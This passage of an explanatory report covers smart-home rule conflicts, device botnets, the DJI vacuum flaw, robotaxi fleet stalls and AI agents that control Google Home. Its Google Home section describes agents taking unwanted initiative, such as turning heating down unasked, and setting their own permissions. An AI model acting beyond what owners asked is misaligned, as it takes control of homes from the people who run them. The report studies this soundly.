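The conventional checker found none of the 50 rules whose conflicts arose through the physical surroundings. Claude did slightly better from the text and much better with the map. Newer models would probably score higher, but even a perfect reasoner cannot work out from rule text which plug powers the camera. Marghalani and colleagues consider the lack of false alarms in the last row optimistic because the worked examples closely matched the test.

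The hardest conflicts were those like the heater and window, where one rule changes the temperature or brightness that another responds to. With the map but no worked examples, Claude found 16 of 31. The map also has to be accurate, and in a real home someone would have to update it every time a device moved.

### Rules written by language models

Language models now write smart-home rules as well as check them. Yu and colleagues' IoTGPT, an agent for SmartThings, can turn a spoken request into a trigger-action rule. The platform then installs the rule and runs it whenever the trigger occurs. A new rule may conflict with an older one even if every device can carry it out, and an owner who reviews the new rule may not remember the old one.

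Making rules easier to write also means more rules, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. A home with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so 10 rules make 45 pairs and 30 rules make 435. Once installed, a rule written by a language model is as fixed as one written by a person. Unlike an assistant that operates the home directly, the model has no part in the decision when the window opens.

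Li and colleagues use language models to simulate the residents. The model receives the time and the indoor and outdoor conditions, then chooses which devices to switch on or off in a simulated home, while a checker looks for policy violations. Including residents' behavior in the tests makes sense because people override their own rules at odd moments. But the evidence that these models behave like residents is weak. The study used Vicuna and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and a sample answer the researchers gave them to imitate gives the same room's temperature as both 0°C and 16°C.

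### Who chose the open window, and who can close it

The owner chose each rule, but nobody planned how the rules would interact. The platform could only send the commands in the rules, so its range of actions was very narrow, and only one heater and one window were affected. People copy popular rules from each other, which can spread the same flaw to more homes. A few IFTTT rules had more than 100,000 adoptions. Even so, each home would go wrong separately, when its own room got hot enough.

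An owner who knows about the chain can easily stop it by switching off either rule before it starts or, once it has run, by disabling the window rule and closing the window. But an owner who is abroad may not learn about the open window for days. Automatic blocking would be faster, but Ozmen and colleagues point out that a system that blocks the door from unlocking while the owner is away might also do so during a fire.

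The people responsible for a home can therefore lose control of it, in the local sense, without any learning, goal or attacker. This is evidence that connected devices can do harm that nobody intended, but not that they can resist correction. In this example, the owner can keep the window shut while the heater runs by disabling the window rule.

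## Device botnets and the exposed DJI vacuum cleaners

Conflicting smart-home rules affect one home at a time, but a botnet can put devices belonging to hundreds of thousands or even millions of owners under one operator's control. Criminals have built botnets from connected devices since at least 2016 without using AI. These cases show how easy it is to gain control of many devices and how long it takes to get them back. In 2026, a flaw in vacuum cleaners made by DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, exposed far fewer devices, and DJI fixed it within about two weeks of finding it.

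### Mirai

Mirai was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In 2016 it spread among home routers, cameras and other devices that still accepted their factory-set username and password. Each infected device scanned for more devices to infect and could receive commands.

The orders were usually to join a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that real visitors cannot get through. Several hundred thousand devices together can overwhelm a large company, even though a single camera can send very little traffic.

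In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked the worm for seven months. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, they found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and controlled 200,000 to 300,000 by the end of September. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, then fell to about 100,000 over the next three months.

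Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that the attacks temporarily crippled the hosting company OVH, the news site Krebs on Security, and Dyn. Dyn ran part of the system that turns website names into network addresses, so when it failed, people couldn't reach other companies' websites that were working normally. OVH reported attacks of more than one terabit (a trillion bits) per second, the largest on public record at the time.

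Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that novice techniques can compromise enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. This supports the first of the five premises, about access to many devices, more strongly than any argument about future AI could. Unlike the worms guided by language models that researchers have since studied, Mirai could not change its approach when an attack failed, but so many devices were open to attack that this wasn't necessary.

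People chose Mirai's targets, and an infected camera could do little except spread the worm and send traffic. But stopping those people would not have ended the problem, because Mirai's code has been public since 2016. Clubic's *Kimwolf* describes how others have kept building new botnets from it.

### Kimwolf

One of these descendants, Kimwolf, appeared in October 2025. Its operators could infect devices behind a home router, which normally shields those devices from the rest of the internet. By January 2026, the security company Synthient had counted more than two million infected devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that two-thirds were Android TV boxes "with no security or authentication built in". These small computers stream video to a television, and most of the infected ones were cheap, unofficial models. Anthropic has used similar hardware to test self-copying AI.

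Nobody knows the exact size of Kimwolf. Another security team, XLab, put it at about 1.8 million devices, according to Digital Watch's *Android botnet Kimwolf infects nearly two million smart devices*. Counting devices is difficult because a home's network address can change. SecurityWeek reports that Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week, roughly six times its own estimate of the number of devices.

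The US Justice Department linked Kimwolf to attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second, about 30 times the size of the attacks on OVH. If all two million devices took part, each had to send only 15 megabits per second, about as much as one high-quality video stream, so an owner whose television still worked would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The department also alleges that Kimwolf issued more than 25,000 attack commands, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports. Some victims lost more than $1 million. The operators rented the botnet out, so whoever chose a target may have had no particular skill and played no part in infecting the devices.

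On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany took down the online infrastructure of Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. He faces one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026). The United States has sought his extradition.

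Taking away the operators' servers can stop them from sending commands, but it does not repair the boxes, so a box that leaves one botnet may join another. Synthient's public disclosure of the weakness in January had already slowed Kimwolf's spread. But by March, several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's methods and were competing for the same devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026).

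### Cleaning up infected homes

An internet provider can identify the customer behind an infected address, which the police and the device's maker often cannot do. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, found that more than 87% of the addresses where Mirai was active belonged to consumer broadband networks. They then tested what happened when a European provider with several million customers notified those whose devices were infected.

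In a randomised trial from November 2017 to April 2018, the provider quarantined 40 customers with infected devices. They could reach only 41 approved sites, including online banking and anti-virus tools, and any other page redirected them to a notice with advice about the infection. The provider emailed the same advice to another 40 customers and did not notify a control group of 43 for 14 days. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if no sign of infection reappeared in the following 21 days.

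They also followed three groups outside the trial: customers the provider had quarantined earlier with an older notice, and the customers of each of two networks where it sent no notices.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Trial: emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Trial: not notified | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
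| Quarantined earlier | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper brand, not notified | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, not notified | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked, but email made no measurable difference. The groups were small, and the gap between 92% and 74% comes from about 3 customers still infected in one group and 11 in the other. A test comparing how quickly the two groups became clean gave a p-value of 0.036, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true benefit could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

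The high figure for people who heard nothing is more surprising. Part of the explanation is that Mirai usually does not survive a restart, so people can remove it unknowingly by unplugging an infected camera. This also fits the slower clean-up among businesses, which probably switch their equipment off less often.

Restarting a device does not fix the weakness that let Mirai in. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Mirai reinfected six of them, taking under two minutes on average for the router and 47 minutes for the slowest device. Yet only 5% of the 97 customers quarantined earlier had another infection in the next five months. The researchers could not find a satisfactory explanation.

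The customers' own efforts explain some of the success. The provider could not tell them which device was infected, and about a third ran anti-virus software on their computers, which does not clean an infected camera. But around 40% of those in quarantine disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email. With a strong enough reason to disconnect devices, people can regain control of one they do not understand.

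The 92% applies only to infections the provider knew about. The provider relied on a daily list that showed roughly a tenth of the infected addresses visible in the researchers' best source. Quarantine was also expensive and unpopular. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and 18 of the 97 in the earlier group said they could not work. Çetin and colleagues doubt that providers have enough incentive to quarantine customers on a large scale, and they warn that clean-up will get harder once attackers write malware that survives a restart.

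### One faulty check at DJI

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's cloud, and built a remote-control app. The app used a security token, a digital key meant to prove that he owned his vacuum. Popular Science reports that the same token gave him access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries.

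He could see through the vacuums' cameras, listen through their microphones and view floor plans of the homes they cleaned. The Verge's report, reposted by Digitpatrox as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, describes a live demonstration in which his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in nine minutes. He had access to more than 10,000 devices, counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. By then DJI had blocked him from steering The Verge's test unit or watching through its camera, but from another country he could still obtain an accurate floor plan of the home it was in.

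DJI described the fault as "a backend permission validation issue", meaning that its servers did not properly check which devices a customer was allowed to access. The company stressed that it had always encrypted the connection between vacuum and server. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data in transit, but it does not help when the server sends the data to the wrong person.

DJI's software failed to enforce permissions for thousands of homes at once. An AI agent with permission to run one vacuum could have reached all the others with much less hacking ability than a break-in normally takes.

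Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, but hackers who took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 used them to chase pets and shout racist slurs, according to The Verge. A vacuum can do only limited physical harm with its motors and speaker, but a similar flaw in the servers that control door locks or heaters would be much more dangerous.

*Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists the case as an AI incident because the vacuum navigates autonomously. This is a stretch, since nothing suggests that the navigation went wrong and the fault was in an ordinary server check. The coding assistant matters more here, because it helped someone who is not a security professional discover the flaw during a hobby project. It could presumably help a less honest person in the same way.

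### Repair with and without a maker

DJI says it found the flaw in an internal review in late January, though Azdoufal doubts this. It released updates on 8 and 10 February. Both ran on DJI's side, so owners did not have to install anything or even know there was a problem.

Every Romo vacuum depended on the same cloud service, so a mistake there exposed vacuums in 24 countries, and a single correction could protect them all. By comparison, a provider needed a help desk and a special network to quarantine 40 infected households, and many customers misunderstood its notice.

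The repair was fast, but the first update missed some of DJI's servers. About half an hour after the company told The Verge that it had resolved the issue, Azdoufal showed a reporter thousands of vacuums still sending him data. DJI then acknowledged the gap. Owners could not check the repair themselves, and outsiders cannot easily verify DJI's statement that it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

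The power to repair every vacuum is closely related to the power to command them all. DJI said that it stored data from Romos in Europe on servers in the United States, but the security researcher Kevin Finisterre told The Verge that this would not stop employees in China from accessing it. The servers' location also would not stop an intruder with an employee's password, or an AI agent that a company had given an engineer's permissions. A central service makes it easier for a maker to regain control of its devices, provided that the maker still controls the service.

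A cheap TV box may have no maker willing to repair it, or none that its owner can identify. Security Affairs' *Kimwolf botnet leverages residential proxies to hijack 2M+ Android devices* reports that Synthient advises wiping or destroying infected boxes. Wiping may remove the malicious program, but a box that left the factory without any security will still have none. Up to two million owners would therefore each have to learn about the problem and throw away a box that still plays films.

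### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition for selling connected products in the EU. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* summarises the main duties, which begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to design secure products and ship them with secure settings. They must also assess security risks and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, which is much shorter than the life of many refrigerators, or for the product's expected life if that is less than five years.

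The Act also applies to makers outside the EU. It treats a maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs the service for one of its functions, such as remote control. Its exceptions include motor vehicles, medical devices and aviation products.

A duty to report problems began earlier, on 11 September 2026. It covers severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

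1. Within 24 hours of learning about the problem, the maker sends an early warning through a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment.
3. For an exploited vulnerability, it sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

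The maker must also tell affected users. National response teams receive the reports and pass them to other EU countries where the product is on sale.

The reporting duty covers devices already sold, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains. The duties on design and repair do not apply to a product that reached the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose.

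#### The vacuums

The Romo flaw came to light seven months before the reporting duty began. If the same thing happened now, the Act would cover it, because the faulty servers count as part of the vacuum. But DJI might not have to report it as an exploited vulnerability. The Act, published on EUR-Lex, counts a flaw as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. DJI attributed nearly all the access it found to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

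The duty to report severe incidents is broader. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, it covers incidents that could undermine a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. A stranger downloading floor plans of other people's homes seems to qualify, although DJI could argue that a researcher's test is not an incident under the Act.

It is less clear that the design rules would have prevented the flaw. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company's account of the episode, lists three security standards that the Romo is already certified to meet, including one for EU radio equipment. Certification evidently does not guarantee that a server checks permissions correctly. The rules on repair would make more difference to owners, since DJI could not stop supporting a vacuum after two years. However, they would not cover a Romo that reached the EU market in 2026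 unless someone substantially modified it later.

#### The TV boxes

Kimwolf easily meets the definition of active exploitation, so a maker that sold the boxes in the EU would now have to report it. But a company that shipped boxes with no security at all is unlikely to watch for attacks or file a report within 24 hours. Authorities may not be able to find the company, either. The Act defines a manufacturer as whoever markets a product under their own name or trademark, which is of little help when the name on the box can't be traced to a company.

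The full Act should help more with future boxes. From December 2027, it should be illegal to place a box without basic security on the EU market, and an importer or distributor that sells boxes under its own trademark will take on the manufacturer's duties. That gives national authorities a company they can pursue, at least when the box comes through a European business and not straight from a foreign seller.

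The Act will do almost nothing about the boxes that Kimwolf has already infected. They are too old for the repair rules, and most are probably outside the EU, since Synthient found the largest concentrations in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. Many will stay vulnerable to new botnets until they break or their owners throw them out.

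## Driverless taxis that stop or misjudge as a fleet

A driverless taxi can do far more physical harm than a vacuum cleaner, and it drives through traffic without anyone approving its moves. Its task is narrow, though, because the passenger chooses the destination and the car can only steer, accelerate, brake and signal to get there. Like DJI's vacuums, one company's taxis share software and remote support, so a failure in either can affect hundreds of cars at once.

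### What the car decides and what remote staff can do

The software in a Waymo taxi chooses the lane, the speed and when to brake. When it is uncertain, it can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a building site where cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car sends a question about which lane they close. The assistant looks at live video from the car and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, then answers. In the most complex cases, the assistant can propose a path. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits and can reject the answer.

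Remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and they cannot steer them. In letters that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) obtained from the industry, Waymo describes one partial exception, a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Tesla, however, lets its staff take over a car that has almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

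Waymo says the car's ability to reject advice from remote assistants protects it against hackers, because an intruder at an assistant's desk could not simply drive the car into a wall. The same restriction prevents legitimate assistants from driving a stuck car out of a junction.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars depend on this help. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often staff intervene. The office also cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. The car was able to reject bad advice but did not do so in this case. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though they do not fully operate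 the car. This seems fair, because someone whose answer determines whether a car passes a school bus is making a driving decision.

### One driver in every car

When Waymo's software misjudges a school bus, every car running that version may repeat the mistake, whereas one person's error doesn't spread to other drivers. In December 2025 the company issued a software recall because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). Updates can also correct every car. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, describes both a recall that followed a single case on a flooded road and a nationwide pause in highway rides while Waymo updated its software.

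General Motors' Cruise, an earlier company, made a mistake of this kind in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Only one Cruise taxi hit anyone, but the others could have followed the same routine of pulling over after a crash when it was unsafe.

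### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to a human assistant working remotely to confirm that it could go, and it waited for a reply.

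Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but in this one many cars needed confirmation at the same time.

The company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026), and the city's evidence in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) give the sequence:

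1. From about noon, some traffic lights were dark. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first hours.
2. At 2:20 p.m. the first fire crew reached the substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews.
3. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual number, and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for one.
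4. At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
5. At 5:43 p.m. a dispatcher called Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue, and was still on hold ten minutes later.
6. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or send them back to their depots.
7. Between 6 and 8 p.m. the city received more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day.

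When cars send questions even slightly faster than staff can answer them, the wait can become long. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with 130 a minute, but at 160 the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new question has 600 ahead of it and waits more than four minutes. The 30 seconds and the request rates are invented, but 70 is roughly the number of assistants Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They served about 3,000 cars, which works only if few cars need help at once.

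Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. One car could stop several times, so the figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts stops rather than cars. Waymo says some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

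The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor eventually bypassed the hotline, texting Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about the fire engine on Grant Avenue.

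Both accounts come from parties to a dispute over regulation. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issues that called for new rules, while the city wants mandatory emergency plans. The city concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. But its count of problems is probably low, because its staff were too busy to record them all, and the ambulance was blocked however the data are interpreted.

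#### The fix

Waymo's main change was a way to mark a region as having a power cut. Cars there use this information to interpret dark traffic lights, so they send fewer confirmation requests. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests so that staff can react sooner.

The change removes part of the human check, so the cars become more autonomous without necessarily driving better. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that this is a reasonable trade-off at dark traffic lights, but a different kind of event could still leave hundreds of cars uncertain how to proceed.

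### Wuhan and later stoppages

A larger simultaneous failure happened three months later in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the streets, some on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

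Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). They said nobody was hurt, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles running into the back of stopped taxis. A system failure would have stopped the taxis even on clear roads, whereas the San Francisco cars faced a real problem on the road and most soon moved on.

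China then suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the suspension also covered Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide and halted expansion and new testing projects.

San Francisco had smaller problems on two later occasions, and the power-cut fix did not help with either. On 4 July 2026 about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic, some with flat batteries, as Clark reports. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor raised the matter with the state. In November several more cars stalled when heavy rain flooded streets up to three feet deep, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

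### Crashes per mile

These failures do not mean that the cars are generally more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than it would expect if people had driven the same distance in the same areas. The figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

The first percentage corresponds to 841 fewer crashes. That implies the taxis had about 185 crashes, or roughly 0.7 per million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1,025, or roughly 3.8 per million miles.

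The comparison counts every crash that involved a Waymo car, regardless of fault, and uses human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark. Quartz (2026) reports that the underlying research was peer-reviewed, but that analysts see limits in the data. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the worst crashes are rare. Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes up to March 2026, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50. The difference is large enough to be convincing, but three crashes are too few to infer much from about fatal ones.

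These figures count only crashes, which is the more serious limit when judging a fleet. If a taxi delays an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything, its miles still count as safe. An average over millions of miles also gives little information about a rare failure that affects all the cars at once.

### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping when unsure is a sensible rule for one car. A driver who cannot tell whether a junction is clear should wait, and the woman under the Cruise taxi would have been better off if it had stayed still. But even a single stopped car can do harm. At a shooting in Austin in 2026, bystanders pleaded with an unresponsive Waymo car to move. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car's side, reached Waymo's staff, got in and drove it into a parking garage. By Waymo's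 account, the episode lasted under three minutes.

That rescue worked because there was one car, a free officer and an assistant who answered. The rule's safety depends on cars becoming unsure at different times. If each of 829 cars had a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any moment, independently of the others, there would usually be one stuck car or none. If a power cut raised that chance to one in ten for every car, about 83 would be stuck. Adding cars to the fleet does not make such an event less likely, and it increases the number that would get stuck. Waymo has since grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*.

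According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some of the taxis stopped in the power cut were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Firefighters who could move a car by hand may be stuck behind it in their fire engine.

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the San Francisco stoppage an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. On this view, the rule can stay if the company has enough staff for when all the cars need help at once. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff. More staff would help with questions like those about dark traffic lights.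 They would probably have helped less in Wuhan, if the fault lay in the system that the cars and staff share. A better default would also depend on where the car is and how many others have stopped. For example, a car could leave the lane before asking for help.

The taxis had no aim of their own in any of these cases, and nothing suggests that they resisted correction. The city still lost control of its streets in the local sense, because its dispatchers could not get the cars moved in time. An off-switch would not have helped the dispatchers, because the cars had already stopped in the junctions. Waymo could suspend rides across the city with one decision, but that did not clear the cars out of the way.

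## AI assistants that operate Google Home

A language model connected to a house can warm a bedroom, start the vacuum and search the doorbell's recordings, and it can combine these abilities for purposes nobody planned. Google is moving its smart-home platform, Google Home, from the older Google Assistant to Gemini, its family of language models. The new version, Gemini for Home, was still in early access in November 2026, but Google plans to retire Assistant the following summer (Schenck, 2026, *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more*). In September 2026, Google also opened the platform to AI agents from other companies.

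### From fixed routines to judgement

An older voice assistant matches what a person says to a known command. If the owner has set up a bedtime routine, saying "good night" locks the doors, lowers the thermostat and turns off the lights, the same way every night. The Tom's Guide article *Google just made a huge smart home move* contrasts this with an agent that first checks the state of the house. The agent could detect that the outside lights are still on or that someone has changed the thermostat, and then choose what to do.

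Gemini already interprets requests loosely. Google (2026) announced in its March release notes that people could ask for lighting like "the glow of the moon" and Gemini would find a suitable colour. Since May, a newer model has let them combine several tasks in one sentence. A poor choice of colour matters little, but a model that can interpret such requests will also interpret "make the house safe for the night", and the owner may fall asleep before finding out what it did.

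### What an outside agent can do

Other companies' agents connect to Google Home through an interface called Home MCP. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Google's server gives the agent a list of available operations. The agent picks one and fills in the details, such as which lamp and how bright. The server carries out the operation and returns the result, which the agent reads before choosing its next step.

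Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that any agent that supports MCP can connect to Google Home. Google named Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw (an open-source agent that people run on their own computers) and its own Antigravity. Clubic's *Google Home s'ouvre à ChatGPT et Claude* adds OpenAI's ChatGPT to the list.

According to AI Central's *Agents At The Door*, the launch version let agents list every room and device in the home, read each device's current state, send it commands and go through the log of past events. The log makes this access much more personal than a remote control. Early testers had agents count the week's loads of laundry, and a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the camera clips.

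At launch, agents could not create automations, Google's name for trigger-action rules. Google removed this limit within two months. Its release notes of 11 November, reproduced in GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026), describe an update that let agents view, create and edit automations, including ones the owner made in the Google Home app. The update also added support for more kinds of device, including thermostats, robot vacuums, kitchen appliances, car chargers and smoke detectors.

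| Ability | 16 September 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List rooms and devices | Yes | Yes |
| Read current states and past events | Yes | Yes |
| Control devices | Yes | Yes, with more device types |
| View, create and change automations | No | Yes |
| Delete automations | No | No, but agents can disable them |
| Unlock doors | No | No |

Google blocks door unlocking whatever else the owner has permitted. The November notes refer more generally to security-sensitive actions that remain blocked.

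Few people can use this yet. Early access is available only in English, to US subscribers to the most expensive Google Home plan, which costs $20 a month. The owner has to create a project on Google's cloud service, configure a consent screen and copy several credentials to the agent. Constantin notes that Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration, so an owner who finds the permission settings too difficult can have the agent set up its own permissions.

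The owner then authorises the connection by signing in to Google. Clubic reports that recognising familiar faces on camera requires separate consent from the household's manager. Whether the owner is also asked to approve each later command depends largely on the agent.

According to Google's help pages, an administrator can turn off another resident's access to activity data such as camera history. A connected agent has access to every device and its event history, so it may be able to see more of the home than a resident whose access has been limited, such as a teenager.

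### Wrong actions and unwanted initiative

Google describes Home MCP on its developer site as a way for personal agents to interact with a home "safely", but warns in its setup guide that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired" behaviour. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* quotes the same warning.

The warning covers two kinds of failure. A wrong action is a failed attempt to do what the owner asked, such as turning off the lamp in the baby's room instead of the one in the hall. Unwanted initiative is when the agent does something nobody asked for, such as turning down the heating because it has decided the family is wasting gas. Better understanding of requests should reduce wrong actions but not necessarily unwanted initiative, because an agent can understand a request perfectly and still do more than the owner wanted.

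#### Evidence from Google's repairs

Google's release notes for Gemini offer a good deal of evidence of wrong actions, because they list what the company had to fix. In March 2026, for people with more than one home, Google limited "turn off all lights" to the home the speaker was in. It also made "turn off the kitchen" affect only lights. In May it fixed a problem with mixing up a.m. and p.m. when setting alarms.

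Some later repairs concern how Gemini handles uncertainty. Tim's *Gemini for Home Update* (2026) reports that since 11 November, Gemini asks a short question such as "which bedroom?" instead of guessing when several devices match a request. Two weeks later, Google fixed a fault that made Gemini lose track of a conversation. Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks Gemini to turn off the lights in a room and then says "turn them on again".

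These are mostly small mistakes that a person in the room would notice at once. The notes give no error rates and concern Gemini, so they cannot show how often Claude or ChatGPT would choose the wrong lamp. They do show that a model can misjudge which devices a request covers. If the user has two homes, the model may turn off the lights in a house where nobody is present to notice.

#### Evidence from tests

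Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *SimuHome*, which simulates devices and their effects on a home. It speeds up time, so a heating schedule that an agent sets for 7 a.m. can run within a short test. They gave 11 models 600 tasks covering 12 kinds of request. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed 54% of the tasks. The models did well on simple requests but had trouble working out needs the user had only hinted at, checking the state of the home, and above all scheduling actions for later.

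*HomeBench*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), tested 13 models on instructions, some of them impossible, such as a request to use a device the home lacks. When an instruction combined several impossible operations, GPT-4o's success rate was 0%. Yu and colleagues found the same problem while building IoTGPT and added steps to correct it.

Both tests used models that are now old, and current ones would almost certainly do much better. But success rates for single commands can overstate an agent's reliability, because household requests often involve several commands. If an agent gets each command right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a five-command request correctly only 77% of the time. At 99% per command, it completes 95% of these requests correctly, so a household that makes two a day would still get about three faulty results a month.

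Both tests mainly measure whether the agent did what the user asked, so they provide little evidence about unwanted initiative. Unwanted initiative is also harder to score, because people disagree about how much initiative they want. Tom's Guide reports that Google expects agents to watch for unusual activity and suggest better ways to use devices. Suppose such an agent finds a heater running in an empty house and turns it off. The owner might be grateful, or might have left it on to keep a cat warm. A benchmark can't be used to judge whether the agent was right to turn it off unless the test includes the owner's reason for leaving it on.

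### Instructions hidden in an invitation

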